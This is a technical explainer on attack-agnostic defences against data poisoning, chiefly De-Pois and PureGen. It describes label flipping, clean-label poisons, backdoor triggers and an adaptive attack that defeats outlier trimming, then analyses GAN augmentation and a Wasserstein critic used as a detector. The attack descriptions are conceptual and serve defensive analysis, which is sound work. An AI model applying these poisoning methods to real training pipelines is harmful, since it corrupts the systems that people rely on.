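# Attack-agnostic defences against data poisoning that use generative models

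## Data poisoning and what "attack-agnostic" can mean

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The first known case dates from 2006 and misled a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, according to the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Most defences built since then each target one kind of poison. An attack-agnostic defence is designed without using knowledge of which poisoning method the attacker chose. Several of these defences depend on a generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling the ones it trained on.

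Suppose a spam filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The word "invoice" occurs in 2 of 100 spam messages and 20 of 100 legitimate ones, so it counts ten to one in favour of a message being legitimate. An attacker then sends 50 spam messages with the word added. Users correctly mark them as spam, and the filter retrains. "Invoice" now occurs in 52 of 150 spam messages, about 35%, against 20% of legitimate ones, so the filter treats it as evidence of spam, even in real invoices. If the attacker does the same with a few hundred ordinary words, the filter blocks so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off. NIST describes an attack like this on Bayesian spam filters, published in 2008.

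Poisoning real systems is hard, but it has happened. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would pass. On VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, someone submitted variants of a ransomware family to make the service misclassify it. Both systems retrained continuously on what strangers sent them. Models trained on scraped web data have a similar weakness. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired domains (recounted in *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026).

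### The main kinds of poison

According to *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), attackers mostly want a model either to perform worse in general or to do something specific on a subset of inputs. Some of the usual names for poisoning attacks describe these aims and others describe the method, so a single attack can have two names.

In **label flipping**, the attacker changes the labels but not the inputs, for example by labelling pictures of cats as "dog". The attacker usually wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. Label flipping requires no knowledge of the model, but it may take a large share of the training set to do much damage. It still works on older kinds of model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar in which simple flips harmed support vector machines, logistic regression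 and random forests. An attacker can also target one particular input by inserting several similar examples with the wrong label.

Poisoning attacks on regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, aim to cause a large prediction error. The attacker may choose both the inputs and the target values of the points they add. The stronger methods search for the points that maximise the model's mean squared error after it has trained on them. Even one crude point can change the model substantially. For example, suppose six houses have one to six rooms, and each is priced (in some unit) at its number of rooms. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1. Adding one false record, with seven rooms and a price of zero, lowers the least-squares slope to 0.25.

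**Targeted clean-label poison.** Here the attacker cannot touch the labels. They may only alter training images slightly, for instance by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale of each pixel value, so that a picture of a frog still looks like a frog and still carries the label "frog". They want one chosen test image to come out as the wrong class. Three methods recur in the literature:

- Feature collision alters the poisons until the network's internal representation of them, their features, sits next to that of the target image. A boundary that takes in the poisons then takes in the target too.
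- Bullseye polytope surrounds the target with poisons in the same feature space.
- Gradient matching picks alterations that push the model's weights, during training, in the direction that training on the mislabelled target would push them.

Han and colleagues altered 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and trained models with no defence. The feature collision attack succeeded in 15–35% of attempts, bullseye polytope in 95–100% and gradient matching in 75–100%, depending on how much the attack could change each pixel.

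In a **backdoor** attack, the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. In BadNets, the first such attack (2017), the attacker pasted a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a target class, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the result as two conditions on the classifier F: F(x) = y for an ordinary test image x with true class y, and F(x + ρ) = y_adv, the class the attacker chose, when the trigger ρ is added to that image. The attacker must therefore also control some inputs after training. Clean-label backdoors, in which the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, typically need more poison. Even so, in tests by Han and colleagues, poisoning 1% of the training set made undefended models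 misclassify 90–94% of triggered images.

**Indiscriminate poisoning** is meant to lower accuracy on all inputs. Methods range from flipping labels to adding faint noise to correctly labelled images. NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals the damage, whereas a targeted poison or a backdoor leaves average accuracy almost unchanged. Bhat and colleagues give indiscriminate poisoning little attention for much the same reason, and add that artists and others might use such noise legitimately to stop models from learning from their work.

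### What each side knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the public interface returns, and grey-box attackers fall in between. In the experiments above, the feature-collision attacker knew the pretrained network that the victim would fine-tune, while the gradient-matching attacker knew only the architecture and training procedure. Whether an attacker knows the defence is a separate question that also matters here. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the poison to survive it.

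Defences also differ in what the defender must know, which is how Han and colleagues classify them. Some methods trust every class label in the training set. Others assume nothing about individual examples and look for statistical outliers, which tends to discard a lot of clean data. A third group needs a trusted set, a small collection of examples that the defender assumes to be clean. The size of this set varies widely. Several methods use 100 images and others use 1,000, while De-Pois, a 2021 defence that trains a stand-in for the clean model, uses 20% of the training data by default, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10.

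The assumption that the trusted set is clean is also less safe than it sounds. Zeng and colleagues, whose study Han and colleagues summarise, tested five defences of this type and found that they failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. In the same study, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that alter the input but keep the label, so checking a few thousand images by eye does not ensure that they are safe.

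### How researchers score a defence

For a defence that flags and removes examples, the detection rate is the share of poisons it catches. False alarms are the clean examples it flags by mistake. Papers report them either as a share of the removed examples or as a share of all clean examples, and the two figures can be very different. SAGE, a filter from Han and colleagues, compares each training image with about twenty verified ones, including two known poisons. Against the mildest bullseye polytope attack, it caught all 500 poisons and removed about 847 images in total. Roughly 41% of the removed images were therefore clean, but these were only 0.7% of the clean images in the dataset.

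The poison success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model makes the error the attacker wanted. For targeted poison, each attempt is a whole experiment with one target image. Han and colleagues ran 20 per setting, so a fall from 15% to zero means three successes became none. For a backdoor, they counted errors over 9,000 triggered test images, which gives a much steadier figure. A defence can lower the success rate without finding most of the poisons. On Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, SAGE found only half of them, and the success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

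Clean accuracy is how often a model trained with the defence classifies ordinary test inputs correctly. Without it, the other measures can mislead. In tests by Han and colleagues, a defence called FLARE held all four backdoors to a success rate of about 10% or less, but the resulting models classified only 46–55% of ordinary images correctly, against about 95% with no defence. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower clean accuracy, so in that case clean accuracy measures the success of both the attack and the defence. It also matters more for defences that rewrite training examples instead of removing them, because they flag nothing and so have no detection rate.

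### Why defences became specialised

Most defences exploit a trace left by one particular kind of poison. Deep k-NN, a filter from 2020, discards a training image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. This suits clean-label poison. If a frog image has been altered so that its features resemble those of aeroplanes, it is still labelled "frog", but its neighbours are correctly labelled "aeroplane". If the attacker can change labels, the neighbours' labels are no longer reliable.

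Defenders of regression models use a different trace, the residual, which is the distance between a point and the fitted line. In the house-price example, the false record lies 3.75 units from the line and the next-worst point lies 2.5 units from it. A defender who drops the worst-fitting record and refits the line recovers the slope of 1. This trimming doesn't carry over to clean-label images, which have no wrong target value to trim, and neighbour voting doesn't work for house prices because they have no classes.

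Backdoor defences are also narrow. One class tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that reliably changes the model's output. NIST notes that these methods generally assume a fixed pattern, so they are poorly suited to triggers that move or vary with the image. De-Pois was a response to this patchwork of narrow defences. The paper compares it with five existing defences on four types of poison to argue that one method could cover the range of attacks.

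Defences still work against some attacks and not others, and their results may differ even between attacks of the same family. Activation Clustering splits each class into two groups by the network's internal activations and discards the smaller group. In the 2026 tests by Han and colleagues, it cut the success rate of Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, from 91% to 4%. With the same dataset and network, it cut the rate of Wicked-BadNets, also a clean-label backdoor, only from 90% to 89%. EPIC, which drops examples whose training gradients look isolated, caught about 448 of 500 bullseye polytope poisons. In the gradient-matching test it caught only 58 of 500 and discarded some 19,400 images. Part of the gap is because the victim model trained from scratch in the gradient-matching test. SAGE lowered the success rate of all four backdoors in Han and colleagues' tests, to between 13% and 46%,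 but did less well than Activation Clustering on Narcissus.

These comparisons come from a team promoting its own method, and the results depend heavily on settings. Peri and colleagues reported in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning Attacks* that their filter caught over 99% of poisons on CIFAR-10. When Han and colleagues re-ran it with different attack settings, it caught between 19 and 219 of 500. It still kept the attacks' success rate to 20% or less, so the re-run supports the original claim of protection better than it supports the detection figure.

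### Three meanings of "attack-agnostic"

People use "attack-agnostic", and similar terms such as "universal", for three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the defence was built without using knowledge of the attack. A stronger claim is that the defence worked against every attack its authors tried. The strongest is a guarantee that the defence holds against any attack within a stated bound, for example any attack that alters at most ten training examples. A proof of such a guarantee is called a certificate, and only some defences come with one.

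*PureGen* illustrates the middle claim. Bhat and colleagues call their method universal because it needs no information about the attack or the classifier, and because it did well against leading attacks including bullseye polytope, gradient matching and Narcissus. Those results are useful evidence, but only about the attacks tested.

The house prices show that a defence designed without knowledge of the attack can pass its tests and still fail. The rule "drop the worst-fitting record and refit" uses no knowledge of how the attacker picks false records. Suppose its designer tests it on several single false records, all far from the line, and it removes every one. An attacker who has heard of the rule then enters the seven-room, zero-price record twice. The fitted line goes almost flat, and the point farthest from it is the honest six-room house, which is 3.4 units away, compared with 2.6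 for each false record. The defender deletes the honest house and refits, and the slope drops to −0.22. The defence has made the model worse, a failure that the tests on single records did not reveal.

De-Pois had a similar problem. In *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022) manipulated handwritten digits with De-Pois in mind, which cut the defence's accuracy on them to well under half.

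A defender also has to assume something. NIST reports a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if many of the dogs in a dataset appear beside a red ball, a classifier may learn to answer "dog" whenever it detects a red ball. The images alone do not show whether the ball is a planted trigger or something dog owners often have. Khaddaj and colleagues made progress by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Every attack-agnostic defence makes some assumption of this sort, such as that poison is rare or that the trusted set is clean.

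### Generative models in brief

For the defences that concern us here, much of the assumption sits in a generative model. Three types matter.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into candidate examples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from real ones. Training rewards the generator for producing examples that the discriminator classifies as real, so its output becomes steadily more realistic. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive the label, so a user can request a particular class, such as a handwritten 7. In a Wasserstein GAN, a later variant, the discriminator is called the critic and outputs a score for how real an example looks instead of a probability that it is real.

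A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed procedure that adds random noise to an image over many small steps, up to 1,000 in the standard version. The trained model can generate a new image from pure noise. It can also take a real image with a moderate amount of added noise and restore something close to the original, though this may remove fine detail such as a hidden perturbation.

An energy-based model assigns each image a number, its energy, which is low for images that resemble the training data. Bhat and colleagues write the probability of an image x as p(x) = exp(−G(x)) · q(x) / Z, where G(x) is the energy, q is a simple reference distribution and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Changing an image in small steps towards lower energy, with a little randomness at each step, makes it more typical of the data.

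De-Pois uses GANs to produce extra training examples and to obtain a critic that scores suspect data. PureGen uses diffusion and energy-based models to purify each training example, rewriting it to remove hidden perturbations. All of these models learn what ordinary data look like, and none requires a description of the attack. Both defences depend on poison differing from ordinary data in a way the model can detect, and on the model having been trained on good enough data.

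## Enlarging a small trusted dataset with synthetic examples

De-Pois needs more clean data than its trusted set contains. Its second stage trains a critic to stand in for the clean model, and a network trained on too few examples tends to memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. The first stage therefore trains a generator on the trusted set and adds the generator's output to that set. (ECLIPSE, a later defence, simply duplicates its scarce clean images.)

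### The conditional GAN and the authenticator

Let G(z | y) be the example that the generator makes from random numbers z and a label y, and D(x | y) the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. In the standard conditional GAN, the two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x | y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z | y) | y))]

Here x is a trusted example with label y. The E on the left is an average over the trusted examples, and the E on the right is an average over random choices of z and y. Training adjusts D to raise V, which happens when D gives real examples a probability near 1 and synthetic ones near 0. It adjusts G to lower V, which happens when D gives synthetic examples a high probability of being real.

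A realistic image is of little use if it doesn't match its label. *De-Pois* (2021) therefore adds a third model, the authenticator, which predicts the label from the example. For classification, this is an ordinary classifier A with the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log A(yₙ | xₙ) − (1/M) Σ log A(y′ₘ | x′ₘ)

where the N pairs (xₙ, yₙ) are trusted examples with their labels, the M pairs (x′ₘ, y′ₘ) are synthetic ones, and A(y | x) is the probability that the authenticator gives to label y for example x. The loss is small when the authenticator confidently predicts the intended labels.

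Regression has no classes, so the authenticator for regression tasks is LASSO, a linear model that minimises Σ (yₙ − w·xₙ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|. The vector w holds one coefficient wⱼ for each input variable, w·xₙ is the predicted value of yₙ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. This penalty sets the coefficients of unhelpful variables to exactly zero, which helps prevent overfitting when there are few examples.

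The design goes back to *A Bayesian Data Augmentation Approach for Learning Deep Models* (Tran, Pham and colleagues, 2017), which uses "authenticator" for the network that separates real from fake, called the discriminator here. In the notation above, the generator minimises L + V. Suppose it produces two images labelled "frog", one clear and one doubtful, and the discriminator gives each a 0.6 probability of being real. The authenticator gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 for the clear image and 0.2 for the doubtful one. The clear image contributes 0.11 − 0.92 = −0.81 to the generator's loss and the doubtful one 1.61 − 0.92 = 0.69, so training pushes the generator towards images like the clear one. *De-Pois* prints different signs at this step. This section uses the signs from Tran and colleagues, which fit the purpose of each network.

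### The expectation-maximisation loop

De-Pois improves the generator and the authenticator together through expectation-maximisation. In the expectation step, the current generator produces a batch of synthetic examples. In the maximisation step, the networks train on the trusted and synthetic examples together. De-Pois repeats the two steps, using the improved generator each time, until the enlarged set reaches a target size. If the defender trusts 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and wants a set as large as the original 50,000, the generator must supply the other 40,000.

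Textbook expectation-maximisation computes an exact average in one step and finds the best possible weights in the other. Neither is feasible for a deep network. Tran and colleagues replace the average with random samples, and accept any new weights that improve on the old ones. They write the quantity to improve as

Q(θ) = average over synthetic sets S of log p(θ | T, S)

where θ stands for the weights of the networks and T for the original data, which for De-Pois is the trusted set. They show that if each round raises Q, it also raises p(θ | T), the probability of the weights given the original data.

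The synthetic examples help the procedure find weights that suit the trusted set, but they do not appear in p(θ | T). The proof gives no guarantee for data that the trusted set does not represent.

### What the Fréchet distance measures

*De-Pois* measures the quality of the synthetic CIFAR-10 images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better. The FID was 15.2 with the authenticator and 51.03 without it, compared with 2.1 for real images.

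To compute an FID, one passes real and synthetic images through Inception, a network trained to recognise everyday objects, and records its internal features. Each set of images then has a mean feature vector μ and a covariance matrix C, which describes how the features vary together. With r for real and s for synthetic,

FID = |μᵣ − μₛ|² + Tr(Cᵣ + Cₛ − 2(CᵣCₛ)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two different samples of real images have slightly different means and covariances, which is why real data do not score zero.

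By this measure the authenticator helped a great deal. The score of 15.2 is surprisingly good, because De-Pois's generator is a fully connected network, whose structure does not encode which pixels are neighbours. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, obtained 11.0 from a diffusion model trained on 45,000 images, using a convolutional network, which does encode this. FIDs from different set-ups are not strictly comparable, so the 15.2 needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

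Even an accurate FID doesn't measure much of what De-Pois needs. It ignores labels, so shuffling the labels of all the synthetic images would not change the score. A generator that reproduced the trusted images exactly would score very well but add nothing to the dataset. Omitting a rare kind of image would hardly change the mean and covariance used to calculate FID.

FID also doesn't always match how useful a generator's images are for training a classifier. Kua and Song compared four generators on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and the variational autoencoder, which produces blurry images, had by far the worst FID. Yet ResNet-18, a standard classifier, was slightly more accurate with the autoencoder's images added to its training data (99.64%) than with those of the other three generators (99.25–99.43%).

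*How good is my GAN?* (2018) proposes a more direct test: training a classifier on generated images and measuring its accuracy on real ones. Early results were poor. *DADA* (2018) recounts an experiment in which classifiers trained on GAN images did only as well as one trained on at most a hundredth of the real dataset, and generating more images did not close the gap. Those GANs did not use labels, so a conditional GAN with an authenticator may well do better.

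### What a generator can add

De-Pois assumes that synthetic examples supply what the small trusted set lacks. But the generator has learned only from the trusted set. Its output depends on that set, on random numbers, and on the assumptions built into the network and its training. The random numbers carry no information about the world. If the design of the generator is fixed in advance, a standard result called the data processing inequality applies:

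I(S; P) ≤ I(T; P)

P is the true source of the data, T is the trusted set, S is the synthetic set, and I is the amount of information that one of these gives about another. The synthetic set cannot contain more information about the source than the trusted set does.

Suppose someone estimates a population's average height by measuring 100 people. If heights in the population have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the estimate has a standard error of 1 cm. They then fit a bell curve to the 100 heights, draw 900 synthetic heights from it, and average all 1,000. The usual formula for 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.32 cm, but the actual standard error is about 1.04 cm. This is slightly worse than before because the synthetic heights centre on the average of the original 100 and add noise.

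*Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019) works out how far a dataset can be enlarged before a checker who knows the true distribution could detect it. For a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions with an unknown mean and a known spread, a set of n examples can grow by roughly n/√d, up to a constant factor. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so for 10,000 examples n/√d is about 180. This result does not limit De-Pois, because real images do not follow a bell curve and a synthetic set can be useful without being undetectable, but it suggests that asking for 40,000 more examples is ambitious.

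The built-in assumptions can make an estimate much more precise, however. Suppose the same researcher wants the share of people taller than 190 cm, which is about 2.3% if the true average is 170 cm. Counting tall people among the 100 gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Reading the share off the fitted curve reduces it to about 0.9 points, which counting would need about 250 people to match. The assumption that heights follow a bell curve lets all 100 measurements inform the estimate, but the estimate may be badly off if that assumption is wrong.

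Particle physicists have studied this effect because they would like to replace slow simulations with fast generators. *GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2020) showed with simple distributions that a GAN's output can be statistically equivalent to a larger sample than the one it was trained on. In an example from *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), a curve fitted to 100 events was equivalent to about 500 events, while a GAN trained on the same 100 was equivalent to fewer than 300, however many events it generated. *Calomplification* (2022) reports larger gains for particle showers in a detector. A generator trained on 1,000 simulated showers produced up to a million, which were equivalent to up to 50,000 from the standard simulator. Beyond that point, the limits of the network and its training prevented further gains.

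Watts and Crow (2024) argue in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* that such gains are possible with no change in the information content of the data. A larger sample can improve statistical significance, but it does not improve the resolution of the measured variables. These studies mostly use smooth distributions of energies and angles, for which smoothing over gaps is reasonable. Filling gaps between photographs is harder, because the midpoint between two trusted images of dogs may not be an image of a dog.

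Kua and Song provide the closest evidence on images. They trained each generator only on the classifier's own data, as De-Pois does, and varied the amount of that data. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers on CIFAR-10 when the starting dataset has 9,000 real images. The synthetic images come from a score-based diffusion model, the best of the four generators in this test. The altered copies are real images that have been cropped, flipped or transformed in other conventional ways.

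| Classifier | 9,000 real | plus 9,000 synthetic | plus 9,000 altered copies | 18,000 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 86.3% | 87.3% | 90.2% |
| ViT | 69.7% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 77.4% |
| Swin-T | 68.6% | 75.7% | 71.5% | 77.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 61.0% | 71.0% | 66.9% | 71.0% |

For ResNet-18, the strongest classifier, adding synthetic images produced about a third of the improvement from adding the same number of new real images. Altered copies, which need no generator, produced half. The weaker classifiers improved more with synthetic images than with altered copies, and for ConvNeXt-V2 the synthetic images were as good as real ones. This is consistent with Axelrod and colleagues' remark that enlarging a dataset adds no new information but may make the existing information easier for some algorithms to use. Kua and Song say they cannot tell how much of the benefit comes from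 restating the training set and how much from the generator's assumptions about images.

None of their generators was a GAN, so the figures do not apply directly to De-Pois. Tran and colleagues used a conditional GAN and found that it beat conventional augmentation on CIFAR-10. But they trained on the full dataset, and their conventional augmentation included only small rotations and shifts.

Kua and Song also derive an upper bound on a classifier's error. For n real images and α synthetic images per real one, the synthetic data add the term 2α/(1 + α) · d to the bound, where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to the same event. Another term, of order 1/√((1 + α)n), shrinks as the dataset grows. With 9,000 real images, the second term can fall by only about 0.01, while d was at least 0.13 for the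 diffusion model in the table. Accuracy rose even though, on these two terms alone, adding synthetic images appears to do more harm than good, so the bound is too loose to predict the result.

Their measurements of d are more troubling for De-Pois. The estimated minimum for the same diffusion model rose from 0.03 when the generator had all 45,000 real images to 0.13 when it had 9,000. For another diffusion model, on MNIST, it rose from 0.13 to 0.72. Shorter training may explain part of the rise, because generators with less data also received fewer updates. Still, a defender with a small trusted set should expect a worse generator.

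### Size, coverage and contamination of the trusted set

In *De-Pois*, reducing the trusted share of the data from 5% to 0.5% lowered the defence's accuracy, the share of examples it correctly sorted into clean and poisoned, from about 90% to 70%. The 90% figure is uncertain. The text gives it for both accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of poisons caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, but the paper's results table averages 82.6% for accuracy and 89.6% for F1. If the lower figure is right, the defence had already lost some accuracy at 5%.

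For CIFAR-10, 0.5% would mean 250 images, or 25 per class. It would be surprising if a generator learned anything useful from so few, and if a defence still correctly sorts 70% of examples as clean or poisoned, much of that accuracy may come from easy cases. Whether 70% is good also depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. If a tenth were poisoned, a defence that labelled every example clean would be right 90% of the time.

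The results also fell when the trusted set lacked whole classes. If no trusted example carries a label, the generator never learns what to produce for it. The critic then learns nothing about the class, and honest examples of it may look suspicious. This can easily happen by accident when classes are uneven in size. Kua and Song used DermaMNIST, a dataset of skin images. After they set some aside for validation, 6,306 training images remained, only 72 of them from the rarest class. A random 0.5% of these images would miss that class about 70% of the time. The defender can prevent this by choosing some examples from each class, but only if they know all the classes and can trust the labels. Unusual varieties within a class are harder to plan for.

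Poison in the trusted set caused a further loss of accuracy. The generator cannot distinguish poisoned training examples from clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 trusted images carry a backdoor trigger and the generator reproduces them at the same rate, an enlarged set of 50,000 will contain about 500. The critic then learns the trigger as an ordinary feature of clean data. De-Pois shares this weakness with the defences that Zeng and colleagues tested.

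A defender cannot ensure that the trusted set is clean by drawing it at random from the training set. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, a random sample of 250 images will contain at least one poisoned image about 92% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100. Someone has to inspect the images or collect them from a safe source. A smaller set is easier to check thoroughly, but the defence worked less well with smaller sets in the stress tests.

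### The missing comparison with trusted data alone

De-Pois's default trusted set for CIFAR-10 has 10,000 images, which is enough to train a usable classifier, but the paper does not report how a model trained on those images alone performs. It compares the enlarged set only with an equally large set of clean data. This comparison can show how close synthetic examples come to real ones, but not whether adding them improves on the trusted set alone.

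The omission matters to a defender who could discard the untrusted data. In Kua and Song's experiments, ResNet-18 reached 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 9,000 images and 94.9% with 45,000. A defence that safely recovers most of the untrusted data could gain up to about ten points, which may justify using it. On MNIST, a fifth of the data gave 99.1% and all of it gave 99.6%, so even a perfect defence could improve on the trusted set by only half a point.

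A classifier trained on the trusted images could also serve as a simple detector by flagging any untrusted example whose label differs from its prediction. If its predictions are right 84% of the time on both clean and flipped examples, it would pass 84% of the clean ones. It would also catch at least 84% of the flipped ones, because a correct prediction always differs from a false label. Its detection accuracy against label flipping would thus be at least 84%, without a GAN, authenticator or critic.

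This detector would do badly against clean-label poison, where the label matches what the image shows, so a generative defence would be more useful there. Measuring how much the synthetic examples contribute would require training the same critic separately on the trusted set alone, the trusted set plus altered copies, and the trusted set plus synthetic examples. The altered copies belong in the test because they helped the strongest classifier in Kua and Song's comparison more than any generator did.

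## The mimic model and its detection threshold

De-Pois trains a second GAN, a conditional Wasserstein GAN, on the enlarged dataset. After training, the defender discards the generator and keeps the critic, which becomes the mimic model. The critic scores every untrusted example together with its label, and De-Pois removes the examples that score below a threshold. The defender then trains the target model, the one they want to use, on the remaining examples.

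### The conditional Wasserstein critic

The Wasserstein distance between two sets of examples is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the amount moved times the distance. By a standard theorem, it also equals the largest gap in average score between the two sets that any scoring function can produce if its slope never exceeds 1, meaning that the scores of two examples never differ by more than the distance between them. The critic is a neural network that learns to approximate the function that produces this largest gap. The slope limit ties differences in score to distances between examples, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains. Without it, the critic could double the gap by doubling every score.

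De-Pois takes its loss from Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, and adds the label y as an input to both networks. The critic D minimises

L = E[D(x̃ | y)] − E[D(x | y)] + λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂ | y)‖ − 1)²]

where x is an example from the enlarged set, x̃ is one from the new generator, and x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a pair of them. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the example, and its length ‖∇D‖ is the critic's slope at that point.

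- The first term is the average score of generated examples. Lowering L pushes it down.
- The second is the average score of examples from the enlarged set. The minus sign means that lowering L pushes it up.
- The third is the gradient penalty, which grows as the slope moves away from 1 in either direction. A larger λ enforces the limit more strictly, and Gulrajani and colleagues used λ = 10 throughout.

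Suppose generated images score −1.10 on average and images from the enlarged set score −0.57. The first two terms then add up to −0.53. If the slope is 1.2 everywhere on the connecting lines, the penalty adds 10 × 0.2² = 0.40, which cancels most of the −0.53.

The generator learns to raise the scores that the critic gives its output. De-Pois updates the critic five times for each generator update.

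De-Pois uses this design instead of an ordinary GAN mainly for its stability. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network architectures on small photographs. With the gradient penalty, 189 exceeded a moderate score for image quality, compared with 42 for the standard GAN loss. The design also seems to have improved detection in De-Pois, since accuracy was at least five points lower with an ordinary GAN in the second stage.

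Only differences between the critic's scores are meaningful. Adding 5 to every score raises the first two averages equally, so L stays the same. This is why the detection thresholds for different datasets look unrelated: −0.986 for CIFAR-10, −0.073 for a small two-class dataset called Fourclass, and 0.683 for house prices. The Wasserstein distance is the gap between two averages. *De-Pois* describes the score of a single example as a Wasserstein distance, but nearly all the CIFAR-10 scores are negative, and a distance cannot be.

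### The argument behind the mimic model

The case for using this critic to find poison runs as follows:

1. A model trained on clean data responds differently to poisoned examples than to clean ones.
2. The critic behaves like the target model would if it had trained on clean data.
3. Therefore a low score from the critic marks an example as poisoned.

*De-Pois* defines the critic and the target model as functionally equivalent if nobody can distinguish their prediction outputs.

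Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because a different score isn't necessarily a lower one. If the examples were points on a line, with all the real ones at 3 and all the generated ones at 1, the best critic's score would rise by 2 between them, for instance from 1 to 3. The slope limit would then allow a poison at 5 to have any score from 1 to 5, so it could score as low as the generated points or higher than every real one. Training never samples that region, so it doesn't determine the poison's score. De-Pois only removes examples with low scores, so it would keep a poison that scored unusually high.

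### A simulated classifier or an outlier detector

It is hard to see how the critic could meet the criterion of indistinguishable outputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes an image and returns ten probabilities, one for each class, whereas the critic takes an image with a label and returns a single number. Gulrajani and colleagues use the word "critic" because the network does not learn to classify. Wei, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, keep the older word "discriminator" but point out that it is "not a classifier at all".

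The target model also plays no part in detection. The detection rule compares the critic's score with a fixed number, although the abstract of *De-Pois* describes comparing the mimic model's predictions with the target model's. If the defender switched the target from a neural network to a decision tree, De-Pois would remove the same examples. To try to break the defence, Anani and colleagues treated the critic as a filter in front of a separate classifier and attacked both.

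Because the critic is independent of the target model, a defender can filter the data before choosing a model, and can use the filter with any model. But this independence also means that the critic does not simulate any particular model.

Read more charitably, the claim could mean that the critic chooses the same labels as a classifier trained on clean data, which would make it a mimic in a useful sense. One could test this by scoring an image with each of the ten labels and taking the label with the highest score as the critic's choice. *De-Pois* doesn't report this test, and the critic would pass it only if it had learned to give a real image a low score when the label is wrong.

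Researchers disagree about whether conditional discriminators learn to judge if an example fits its condition. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026) gives the usual view, that such a network judges both realism and fit. But *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) points out that an ordinary conditional discriminator receives real images with matching text and synthetic images with arbitrary text, but never real images with the wrong text. It can therefore do well, at least early in training, by ignoring the text and rejecting whatever looks synthetic.

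*Are conditional GANs explicitly conditional?* (Boulahbal, Voicila and Comport, 2021) tested whether a conditional GAN's discriminator checks that an image matches its input. They trained pix2pix, a conditional GAN that turns a map of labelled regions into a photograph, on street scenes. They then paired 500 real photographs that the network had not trained on with the wrong maps. The discriminator accepted 99.9% of these mismatched pairs as real. Several other ways of feeding the map into the network gave no better result. When they added mismatched pairs to the training data as examples of fakes, the discriminator rejected 91.9% of mismatched pairs.

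These results don't transfer directly to De-Pois, because a map of a street contains far more detail than a single label from ten classes, and pix2pix does not use the Wasserstein loss. Boulahbal and colleagues also studied CIFAR-10 with single labels, but measured only the generator. A separate classifier recognised the requested class in 86.5% of the images from BigGAN, a conditional GAN, and in 92.0% after they added mismatched pairs to BigGAN's training. The gain suggests that the original discriminator had not fully learned to use the labels. However, a generator that sometimes produces the wrong class gives the discriminator some training in detecting wrong labels.

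De-Pois did detect most flipped labels on Fourclass, so its critic must have learned something about labels there. But Fourclass is an easy case because its examples are points in a plane. Early in training, a poor generator will scatter points over the whole plane, so the critic learns to give low scores to points in regions where their label never occurs. With images, the critic would learn to give a low score to a frog labelled "dog" only if the generator produced convincing frogs when asked for dogs. De-Pois could avoid relying on such accidents by training the critic on trusted images with deliberately wrong labels, as Boulahbal and colleagues did.

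The critic also differs from a classifier in that its scores depend on the generator it trained against. *cGANs with Projection Discriminator* (2018) describes a discriminator as an "increasingly meticulous critic of the current generator". If the generator matched the enlarged set perfectly, the first two terms of L would cancel for every critic. The penalty would still favour a slope of 1, but nothing would determine which images scored higher. De-Pois stops training when both networks' losses have settled. The critic it keeps has learned to tell the enlarged set from generated images by the faults the generator still had at about that time, which poisoned images may not share.

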